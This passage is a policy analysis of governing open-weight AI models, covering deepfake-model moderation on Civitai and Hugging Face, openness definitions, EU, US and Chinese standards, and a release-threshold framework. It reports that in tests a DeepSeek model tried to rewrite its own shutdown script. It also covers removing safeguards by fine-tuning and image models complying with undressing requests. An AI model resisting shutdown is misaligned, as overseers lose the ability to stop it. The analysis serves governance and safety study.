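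The models stayed up, and Civitai users uploaded almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models in December 2024. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe had handled payments for sites that produced non-consensual porn while refusing to serve the adult industry.

After payment companies began to press Civitai in 2025, it banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money with images of real people and made those images harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). It still lost its card processor from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month, it also announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to pressure from payment companies and the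 outlet's own reporting, and says Civitai attributed it partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe.

The order of events supports much of this account, though a news outlet has some interest in crediting its own work. Journalists had documented the abuse for well over a year, but Civitai didn't ban the models until it stood to lose its income from card payments. New laws probably helped, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the payment companies, which may have been worried about the same laws.

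Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, but it had given users notice, and some saved copies first. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face. They had new, generic names such as "Test model", but users could identify each file through a separate website.

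Other users moved their models to the site Tensor.Art, until payment companies pressured it to add its own restrictions. In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) describe how makers of such images trade resources across several forums and platforms. The more skilled tend to gather on 4chan and the less skilled on Reddit. As with other removals, the ban probably hindered casual users most. That matters because people who want to humiliate a classmate or a colleague usually aren't experts.

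### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, in ConductAtlas' archive of company terms, holds a version dated 10 April 2025 and last captured unchanged on 21 October 2026. That version requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their content to make child exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove or block access to content and suspend or close accounts. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* adds that the company reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content if advances in AI create new risks.

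The policy is less clear about models that imitate real people. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that such models probably violated the rules they read, but in July 2025, 404 Media found no explicit ban on them in the policy. A revision in April 2025 may explain the difference.

Like other hosting platforms, Hugging Face can choose from several measures, all of which have gaps.

| Measure | What it can achieve | Main gap |
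|---|---|---|
| Removing a model | Ends easy access on that site | Copies remain elsewhere |
| Gating, which makes users accept conditions before a download | Creates a record and deters some users | Anyone can accept conditions and ignore them |
| Labels, such as "not for all audiences" | Warn users and help filters | Uploaders can leave them out |
| Checking uploaders' identity or proof of consent | Makes it riskier to upload a model of someone else | Takes anonymity away from harmless hobbyists too |
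| Reporting channels | Let victims and researchers raise problems | Somebody has to find the model first |
| Matching files against a list of banned ones | Catches exact copies under new names | Misses any copy that someone has altered |

Reporting a model through its Hugging Face page opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation*. This can be uncomfortable for a victim, since a woman who reports a model of herself could draw more attention to it. The company also accepts reports by email.

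Moderators sometimes hide a tool instead of removing it. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, responded to a private report about a web tool by hiding it from the public and offering to restore it once its owner had cleaned up the image gallery or added safeguards. In another case, no-mad told an owner that a tool's provider is responsible for keeping it within the law. This approach is reasonable for a careless hobbyist, but it assumes that the owner wants to cooperate.

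Journalists have tested how Hugging Face responds to more serious violations. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found a model, available for almost five months, for making sexual images of an actress in which she looked like a teenager. The reporters sent Hugging Face links to all the models they had reviewed, and the company removed some of them but did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

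Hugging Face's policy also prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up other models by the same creator, as well as some by other people that were also advertised for attacks. It didn't explain why it treated them differently.

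A model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for crime, since security researchers use such models too. Under its policy *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, the software-hosting site GitHub therefore judges a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. This approach makes sense for honest projects, but if marketing decides the outcome, an uploader can keep a model online by renaming it, as the people who copied Civitai's models did.

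None of these investigations measured what share of rule-breaking models Hugging Face removes. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to publish how many notices they receive and how much content they take down. Even complete figures would leave out rule-breaking models that nobody had reported. Estimating the share would require examining a random sample of models.

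### Tools that run on the platform

Hugging Face stores model files and also hosts Spaces, which let people run a model in a web browser. Many Spaces run on Hugging Face's own computers, so the company can stop abuse there in ways it can't once someone has downloaded a model.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had GLM-5.2 read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent of these checked their outputs for explicit content, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

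A Space without a filter could still be safe if the model behind it refused improper requests. To test this, the researchers gave nine leading image-editing models an artificial picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to undress her, and seven complied.

They also ran image-editing Spaces for a week to learn what people wanted. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 requests, 73 percent were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83 percent were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture, and 6.7 percent (about 53) involved a minor. Only 3.6 percent of the requests concerned a recognisable public figure.

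Bouchaud and Semenzin seem too confident in calling the 73 percent a lower bound on the grounds that they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. A user who got an error message may have tried again in different words, which would count as another request. A language model sorted the requests, although the researchers checked some of its answers. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The finding that many people use such tools for this purpose doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

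Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but said it wasn't technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. In a letter from the US Congress' Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain this and to say how many such tools it had identified and removed. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission said it was examining the findings.

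Hugging Face could require the most popular image-editing Spaces to include a filter, though a single filter for all 1.5 million Spaces may be impractical because each runs its own code. The few Spaces that checked their outputs mostly used a ready-made safety checker from Stable Diffusion, so their owners didn't have to build one.

### Restrictions that vanish in copies

Some rules a platform might enforce come from the original developer's licence. On Hugging Face, 12.1 percent of models have a "responsible AI" licence, which forbids certain uses, and 61.5 percent have an ordinary open-source licence, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025). Developers already struggle to enforce such restrictions against people who know about them, and many users may never learn of them because the restrictions disappear when somebody adapts the model or builds it into software.

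Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited the licences of 1.6 million models, 364,000 datasets and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the cases where an application used a model, the application had a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictive terms. For example, a developer might forbid using its model for surveillance, but a programmer could build the model into a photo tool with a licence that permits everything. A company that adopted the tool would have no warning of the ban. The audit doesn't show how many people then used a model in a forbidden way.

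*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same drift from model to model on Hugging Face, where modifiers tended to start from a restrictive licence and publish under a looser one. Its authors ranked the site's licences to match the direction of as many licence changes as possible. The best ranking fitted 84 percent of the changes, and seven of its first eight licences were commercial or otherwise restrictive. The authors suspect that pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action.

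Some of this is probably carelessness, which software could catch. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares almost 200 licence terms and can resolve 86.4 percent of the conflicts in applications. A platform could run a similar check at upload and ask the uploader to restore the missing terms, but the platform would need to know which model the new one came from.

### Tracing a modified model

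Modifiers often name the original model on the model card, and an honest statement there is enough. If it's missing or false, an investigator can look for other evidence:

- An exact copy has the same hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. 404 Media used hashes, names and old addresses from Wagner and Cetinic's records to find Civitai's deleted models on Hugging Face. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.
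- Training software often writes notes into an adapter file, and Wagner and Cetinic extracted such notes from files they had downloaded. An uploader can delete them.
- The weights themselves can reveal a relationship. Light fine-tuning changes most of a model's numbers only slightly, so the result resembles its parent far more than it resembles an unrelated model. An adapter also works only with a compatible base model, which narrows the search.

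These methods work best against people who aren't trying to hide. Heavy retraining, or blending several models together, makes a model's weights less similar to the original's. A new model that only learned from another model's answers may share no weights with it. Developers can also watermark the images a model makes, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that users may be able to remove the watermarks after downloading the model. Casper and colleagues list tracing among the open technical problems.

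Even a perfect trace identifies only a model. If a school finds a fake nude of a pupil, knowing the base model doesn't reveal who made the picture. Tracing is more useful for warning users of related models about a flaw or finding other copies of a file that a platform has already banned.

### Platforms as enforcers

Platforms have a strong practical claim to enforce rules after release because there are few large ones, they hold the files, and they can act against all of an uploader's models at once. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded all of Civitai's "Celebrity" models, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such users as well as deleting their models. Civitai also dealt with 50,000 models far faster than a court could have.

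A platform that acts quickly can also remove things that it shouldn't, or apply rules on political satire to one leader and not to another. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, citing a clause in the licence of the underlying software. A co-founder made one of the removals, objecting to the use of models for "political purposes". Yet similar models of President Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

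According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's uploaders can complain to the company and then, under the Digital Services Act, take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts. Users have no comparable protection when a card company threatens to stop serving a platform. Payment pressure got results at Civitai that years of complaints hadn't, but payment companies act in their own commercial interests and may next object to something lawful and harmless.

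Deleting models limits access to them, even though copies will probably move elsewhere. 404 Media found about a tenth as many models on Hugging Face as Civitai had deleted. More copies surely exist in places nobody has searched, but people can no longer find them by typing a celebrity's name into a popular website. Platforms could make copying harder by sharing lists of hashes, as long as somebody also looked for altered versions.

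The dependence on outsiders is harder to excuse. Hugging Face acted on several of the models described here only after a journalist sent it a list, and journalists can't check 2.9 million models. Its independence is also in doubt now that it belongs to Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models and has campaigned for open AI. Platforms should therefore have the first duty to remove models that break the rules, but they shouldn't be the only ones who write those rules or judge how well they work. Independent researchers need access to records of reports and removals to test platforms regularly instead of waiting for a scandal. Hugging Face serves universities and large businesses as well as hobbyists, so card companies probably have less influence over it than they had over Civitai, and governments may have to apply the pressure instead.

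## How standards for open models have been written

Hugging Face and Civitai mostly enforce their own rules. Standards bodies could write common rules for platforms, developers and auditors, as Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023. Non-profit groups, state agencies and companies have since written a good deal, but most of it doesn't help anyone decide whether to publish a model's weights.

Suppose a developer has just finished a model that is good at hacking. Four kinds of standard could apply to it:

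- A definition settles what the developer may call the model, for example whether it is open source. It has no bearing on whether the model is safe.
- A management standard describes how a company should organise its work, such as who assesses risks and who approves a release. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is of this kind. A company can follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model.
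- A technical test standard describes how to measure something, so that two laboratories testing the same model get the same result. For an open model, it would have to cover how hard testers should try to remove the safeguards.
- A release threshold states which test results should stop the developer from publishing the weights.

There are already definitions for open models and management standards for AI in general. Agreed tests for open models are still at an early stage, and work on release thresholds has barely begun.

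### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained the best-known definition of open-source software since the late 1990s. It began considering AI in 2022. Volunteers examined four AI systems, including Meta's Llama 2, and voted on which components people would need in order to use, study, change and share them. The OSI then revised the text through a series of public drafts and published its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024.

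Under the definition, a developer must let anyone do those four things for any purpose. It must publish the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and detailed information about the training data. It doesn't have to publish the data itself, but the information must be enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer therefore has to describe all the data, including any it can't share, and say where others can obtain the parts that are public or for sale.

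This compromise on data caused the main dispute. The Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation, two American non-profits, wanted a stricter rule because nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. The OSI replied that developers often can't lawfully share data. For example, a hospital may be able to train a useful model on patients' records but can't release those records. Copyright law also differs between countries, so a developer may be allowed to train on a web page but not to distribute copies of it.

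The OSI's rule is more practical, but it makes auditing harder. A developer could meet the definition by describing its private dataset, but outsiders couldn't search that dataset for abuse images the way the Stanford team searched LAION's.

Meta objected for the opposite reason and rejected the idea of a single definition. Its Llama licence forbids certain uses and requires very large companies to ask permission, so Llama would fail however much Meta disclosed about its data. A few research models, such as Pythia and OLMo, pass. Mozilla's survey of sixteen releases showed that the leading developers have mostly ignored the definition. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says that openness in practice varies widely between companies, and that the AI Alliance, an industry group led by IBM and Meta, promotes open innovation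 with few enforceable standards.

Open-source status can bring legal benefits. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers needn't keep the usual documentation for free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. But EU law has its own test of what qualifies as open source, so the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has little influence over who benefits.

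The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software with money from member companies, took a different approach. Its Model Openness Framework, which White, Haddad and colleagues published in March 2024, sorts models into three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the weights, the model's architecture and documents such as a model card and test results.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model.
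- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, a research paper and intermediate versions of the model.

The components must also have suitable licences. Developers answer questions on a website, which assigns the class from their answers, so the result depends on their honesty.

Tse and colleagues describe both texts as treating openness as a spectrum, but only the Linux Foundation's classes do, since a model either meets the OSI's definition or doesn't. The classes are more informative for an auditor because they show what is missing, and a company choosing a model for its product could use them in the same way. Neither text indicates how dangerous a release is. A Class I release of a model that was good at hacking would give attackers more to work with than a Class III release of the same model.

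### Official standards in Europe and the United States

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write technical standards for the EU's AI Act. A company that follows such standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. The standards were due by the end of April 2025 but weren't finished in time. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A month later, the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's duties, partly because the standards weren't ready.

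The delay has limited effect on open releases because the Commission requested these standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. A bank that used AI Singapore's version of Qwen to assess loan applications could rely on the standards, but they wouldn't have helped Alibaba or AI Singapore decide whether to publish the model.

For general-purpose models, the EU relies on its code of practice, which independent experts wrote in under a year after consulting nearly a thousand participants. The EU can therefore produce rules quickly when it bypasses the formal standards process. The code includes a standard form on which developers record a model's licence, technical details, intended uses and datasets. Tse and colleagues explain that if an open model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.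 But the code lets each company set the level of risk it will accept, so in this respect it is closer to a management standard than to a release threshold.

American guidance has the same gap. In July 2024, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written by the institute that later became CAISI. The draft advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, manage it before release and respond to misuse afterwards. It also advises them to protect models from theft, which no longer matters once the weights are public. A second draft, from January 2025, added advice on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons, and gave more attention to marginal risk and to companies other than the original developer.

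NIST stopped taking comments on the second draft in March 2025 and hadn't issued a final version by the end of that year. Both drafts are voluntary and let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. In March 2026, NIST published a separate report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems in use, which Tse and colleagues cite on how little developers can see after releasing an open model. The report is useful background but doesn't tell developers what to do before release.

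### China's yearly framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe version 2.0 as non-binding but think it shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026. Research institutes, companies and other specialist bodies drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report on the state news agency's website, 新华网, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's own centre for data and technology among the drafters. Neither account of the drafting mentions open-source communities or charities.

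Version 3.0 lists weaknesses in both open and closed models. Developers of closed models design their safeguards alone, so outsiders struggle to check them and users can't adjust them. With open models, other people can remove or weaken the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy.

Version 3.0 keeps the concern about open models, but it is less clear whether it keeps the same remedies. Tse and colleagues attribute the call for shared rules, warnings to users and stated prohibitions to version 2.0, but their bibliography lists version 3.0 as the source.

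Officials and advisers explained the new version in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on 央广网, the state radio website. The government concentrates on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies have the main responsibility for safety from design to withdrawal. A researcher at the Academy described three layers of assessment, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

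China has a plan for who should check models, but Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's centre, admitted that the testing was incomplete. He said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to control a system) in open-source components, and the strength of safeguards.

### A release threshold for open weights

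In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which comes closest to a release threshold for open models. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia AI and the other three for Z.ai. They discussed the subject at workshops in Paris and Shanghai and took comments from outside researchers, including Casper.

The framework adapts an earlier one that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory completed in July. Many of the earlier safety measures relied on a developer being able to check customers' identities, filter their requests or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues looked for measures that would still work after the developer lost that control.

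They ask developers to weigh four factors:

- The deployment environment is where and how people will run the model. An open model can end up anywhere, from a hospital to a hobbyist's computer.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm with it, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model.
- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For an open model, this means the most that a well-equipped attacker could get out of it through further training.
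- Societal resilience is how well society could withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the other three factors exceeds what society's resilience can absorb. The same ability can therefore be acceptable in a closed model and unacceptable in an open one. Whether a model crosses the threshold can also change over time. If software makers learned to deliver security fixes within hours, a model that could turn those fixes into attacks would become less dangerous.

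The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | What the developer has concluded | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model to do harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems through available feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, limit access to vetted or approved users, or offer an API while assessing whether to publish the weights |
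| Red | The model crosses a red line in a field such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |

The rules for open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed yellow-zone model can sell it to the public if it monitors customers and blocks dangerous requests, while the developer of an open one has to limit who gets the model. If a model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, hosting platforms, deployers and others have to limit the damage.

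To place a model in the green zone, the developer has to consider versions that no longer refuse harmful requests, as well as the model as released. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, a necessary step before an open release.

The framework doesn't quantify any of this. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each factor, and they accept that different actors "will reach different conclusions about the same model". Two companies could therefore put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework. An auditor could check that a company had considered the four factors, but would struggle to prove it had chosen the wrong zone.

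It is unclear whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues refer to "the receiving society", but anyone in the world can download an open model. A large bank may withstand attacks that would shut down a small hospital in a country with few security specialists. Judging a model by the bank's defences would permit many more releases than judging it by the hospital's.

Tse and colleagues left the risk of losing control of an AI system out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Some of Concordia AI's own test results suggest otherwise. In late November, it reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the weights run the model without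 the provider's safeguards, though they can add their own. One behaviour in one set of tests doesn't settle the question, but the next version of the framework should probably cover loss of control.

Z.ai also has an obvious conflict of interest. It makes the kind of model that the framework governs, and a developer that uses the framework decides for itself which zone its model belongs in. Z.ai may have given the authors a better idea of what developers can realistically do, but it also benefits if the thresholds it helped write are vague. Özcan and colleagues had already proposed a tiered system in which developers would have to demonstrate safety before opening a model. Z.ai's part in writing the framework would matter less if outsiders had to check such a demonstration for every yellow-zone model.

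### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Axios reported that when Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai gave access first to vetted security partners and then to API customers, before releasing the weights to the public.

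Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes him from a Reuters report. Wagner also commented on drafts of the framework, so he isn't a disinterested observer, but no earlier Chinese case is widely known, though American developers had delayed open models for safety before.

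The release came about three months before the framework, so it didn't test the framework's rules. Under those rules, Z.ai seems to have treated GLM-5.3 as a yellow-zone model at first and then published it as if it were green. Z.ai announced how long the delay would last, which suggests it expected to publish the weights regardless of the test results. Two weeks of testing can improve a model's safeguards and give defenders some warning, but it works as a threshold only if a bad enough result would stop the release.

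Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at coding and at carrying out long tasks solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June. This raises a harder problem, because anyone with similar skill, data and computing power could in principle have made the same improvements.

Under the framework, a developer should judge an open model by what such a well-equipped actor could turn it into. GLM-5.2's developer should therefore have treated it as having much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability before GLM-5.3 existed. The threshold is demanding, because in this case the developer would have had to estimate in June what its own engineers would achieve by August.

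Z.ai also added safeguards to GLM-5.3 that were meant to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive security work. These are useful on Z.ai's own service, but NIST noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

The staged release was better than an immediate one because security partners saw the model before criminals did. It would have been more useful if Z.ai had published what the partners found and what result would have led it to keep the weights private.

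### Proposals from other companies

Companies made two other proposals in July 2026. Nvidia announced an Open Secure AI Alliance of industry leaders on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. On 31 July, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

Tse and colleagues cite both Nvidia and Thinking Machines for the argument that open models help defenders, who can inspect and adapt them and run them on their own computers when looking for flaws or responding to an attack. They also cite Nvidia on competition and Thinking Machines on staged release, which lets developers and defenders watch how people use a model before access widens. These points are reasonable, but they don't set a threshold. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, so its alliance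 is unlikely to produce a rule that would keep weights private.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes limits on when the company will release the weights of future models. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek will now approve online service and the release of weights separately, so a model considered safe enough for its website won't automatically qualify for download. The policy also refers to red lines from the July framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an early sign that one organisation's thresholds can spread to others.

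DeepSeek will decide whether to release each model by comparing it with the strongest open model at the time and with the leading closed models available through an API. The first baseline shifts as stronger open models are released, a kind of problem Özcan and colleagues criticised in OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss. The second comparison can overlook the safeguards that make a closed model less useful to criminals than its test scores suggest.

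DeepSeek's separate approval is the better part of the policy, and other developers could easily copy it. But the company wrote the conditions, will carry out the comparison and can change the policy. Concordia AI helped write both frameworks, tested a DeepSeek model and employs a researcher who commented publicly on Z.ai's release. China has few independent organisations with this expertise, so the same people may both write the rules and check whether companies follow them.

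### Whether standards bodies should lead

| Standard | Who wrote it | Kind | Time taken | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | OSI and volunteers | Definition | About two years | Some research models, few well-known ones |
| Model Openness Framework | Linux Foundation staff, academics and company engineers | Definition in three classes | First published in March 2024 | Voluntary self-assessment |
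| European AI standards | CEN and CENELEC | Management and technical standards for high-risk uses | Requested in May 2023, missed the April 2025 deadline | Voluntary, with a legal advantage for companies that follow them |
| Misuse guidance | NIST | Mainly a management standard | Two drafts in six months, no final version by the end of 2025 | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 with state institutes and companies | Mainly a management standard | A new version each year | Non-binding |
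| Open-weight framework | Concordia AI and Z.ai | Release threshold without numbers | About four months after the framework it adapts | Voluntary |

Formal standards bodies are too slow to set thresholds for particular models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor in October, while the European committee has spent years on a single set of standards. A rule that named a hacking test and a pass mark would probably be out of date before the committee finished voting on it.

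Speed matters less when a standard covers methods that stay useful from one model to the next. It could require developers to remove a model's safeguards before testing it, report how much effort they put into removing them, and let outsiders repeat the work. These requirements would still apply when a stronger model appeared. Public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute could choose the specific tests and replace them as models improved.

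Large companies have an advantage in almost every process because they can pay experts to attend meetings for years. Corporate Europe Observatory found in a 2025 study that more than half the members of the European AI committee worked for companies or consultancies, while only about a tenth represented civil society. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its count of committee members is fairly easy to check. Companies bring knowledge that a standard needs, but they may write duties they already meet and leave out tests that their next model might fail.

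Only the OSI's definition came from a process led by a civil society group. Even the OSI accepts sponsorship from large technology companies, although a charitable grant supported its work on AI. Its definition is clear, and the public could follow each draft, yet the most important developers feel free to ignore it. TC260 has much closer ties to the companies that make the leading open models and to the state that regulates them, but charities and volunteer communities have no visible part in writing its framework. Public money for travel and staff time would help civil society groups take part in writing standards in Europe, but it would do little where they aren't invited.

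The Chinese, European and American processes are also separate, which is a problem because the same weights circulate in all three places. Moonshot could follow TC260's framework and still leave a European bank without the documents it needs. Shared test methods could reduce this problem even if governments agreed on nothing else. The British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together, and a Chinese laboratory with the weights could repeat any tests they made public. Tse and colleagues also drew on European, American, British and Chinese documents, so there is already some common ground.

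Agreeing on thresholds would be much harder. Tse and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel considers shared thresholds urgently necessary, but governments can accept different levels of risk from the same model. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing didn't consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 unacceptable, because they were distributed openly. A hospital manager in another country might disagree, and testing the models' hacking ability couldn't show who was right.

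Standards bodies are therefore well placed to lead on definitions, documentation and test methods, provided that they publish drafts and pay for independent people to take part. How much risk to accept is a political choice. Engineers can estimate how often a model would break into a hospital's network, but a government accountable to the hospital's patients has a better claim to decide what rate is acceptable.

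## What governments have done and where their powers end

A government that thinks an open model is too risky needs authority over someone who can act on that judgement. That is the developer before release, and anyone who hosts, sells or uses copies within the government's borders afterwards. The European Union, the United States and China have all tried to govern open models, and the limits of their powers differ.

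### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for large models on the provider, normally the organisation that developed the model. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

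Providers of open-source models needn't write the documentation, inform the companies that build on their models or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, which makes sense because nobody can work those out from the weights. The law firm Freshfields calls the conditions for this exemption stringent and sorts them into three areas, which cover the following:

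- The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. A licence for research only doesn't qualify, and neither does one that restricts companies above a certain size.
- The provider can't charge for the model, though it can sell optional services alongside it.
- The weights must be public, together with information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

Meta's Llama licence fails both the first condition and the OSI's definition. GLM-5.2 should pass more easily, since Z.ai published it under the permissive MIT licence. These details come from non-binding guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*.

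Exempting foreign providers from appointing an EU representative is harder to defend. The exemption helps a large company in Beijing as well as a small charity in Brazil, and it leaves the Commission with nobody in the EU to answer its questions.

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or that the Commission has designated it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would fall just short, at 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 35 trillion tokens, it would cross the threshold, and its developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer would also have to evaluate the model and report serious incidents, even if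 the weights were public. This seems a sensible place to end the exemption, because publishing a dangerous model's weights makes it easier to study but doesn't reduce the danger.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone who changes a model enough can become a provider. The European Commission's test compares the computing used for the change with the computing used to train the original model. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the fallback figures for when the training figure isn't available.

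| What the modifier knows about the original model | Computing above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| How much computing its training took | One third of that amount |
| Only that it poses systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Only that it doesn't pose systemic risk | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

Few modifiers will come close to these figures. For the model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a modifier would have to use more than 3 × 10²⁴ to cross the threshold, equivalent to training it on another 10 trillion tokens. Removing the safeguards by training on 10 million tokens of examples would use about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of that threshold.

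Oddly, the rule also makes a company that adapts a model more likely to take on a provider's duties when the original developer keeps its computing figures secret. If the modifier in this example didn't know the original figure, the threshold would drop about ninetyfold, to 3.3 × 10²².

The Commission says its approach lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation, which is reasonable for the makers of harmless Qwen derivatives. But the Act's rules for providers, like SB 53, do not cover most of the people who remove a model's safeguards.

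### What the Commission can do to a provider

For the first year, the Commission couldn't enforce the duties on providers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model.

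A recall would work against a hosted service, but for an open model the European Commission would need Hugging Face to stop European downloads and businesses to switch to another model. A bank would probably comply because it has to satisfy its own supervisors, but a hobbyist with the file on a home computer might never hear of the order.

Fines work best against companies that do business in Europe, such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services there. But a start-up that only publishes model weights may have no European office or revenue.

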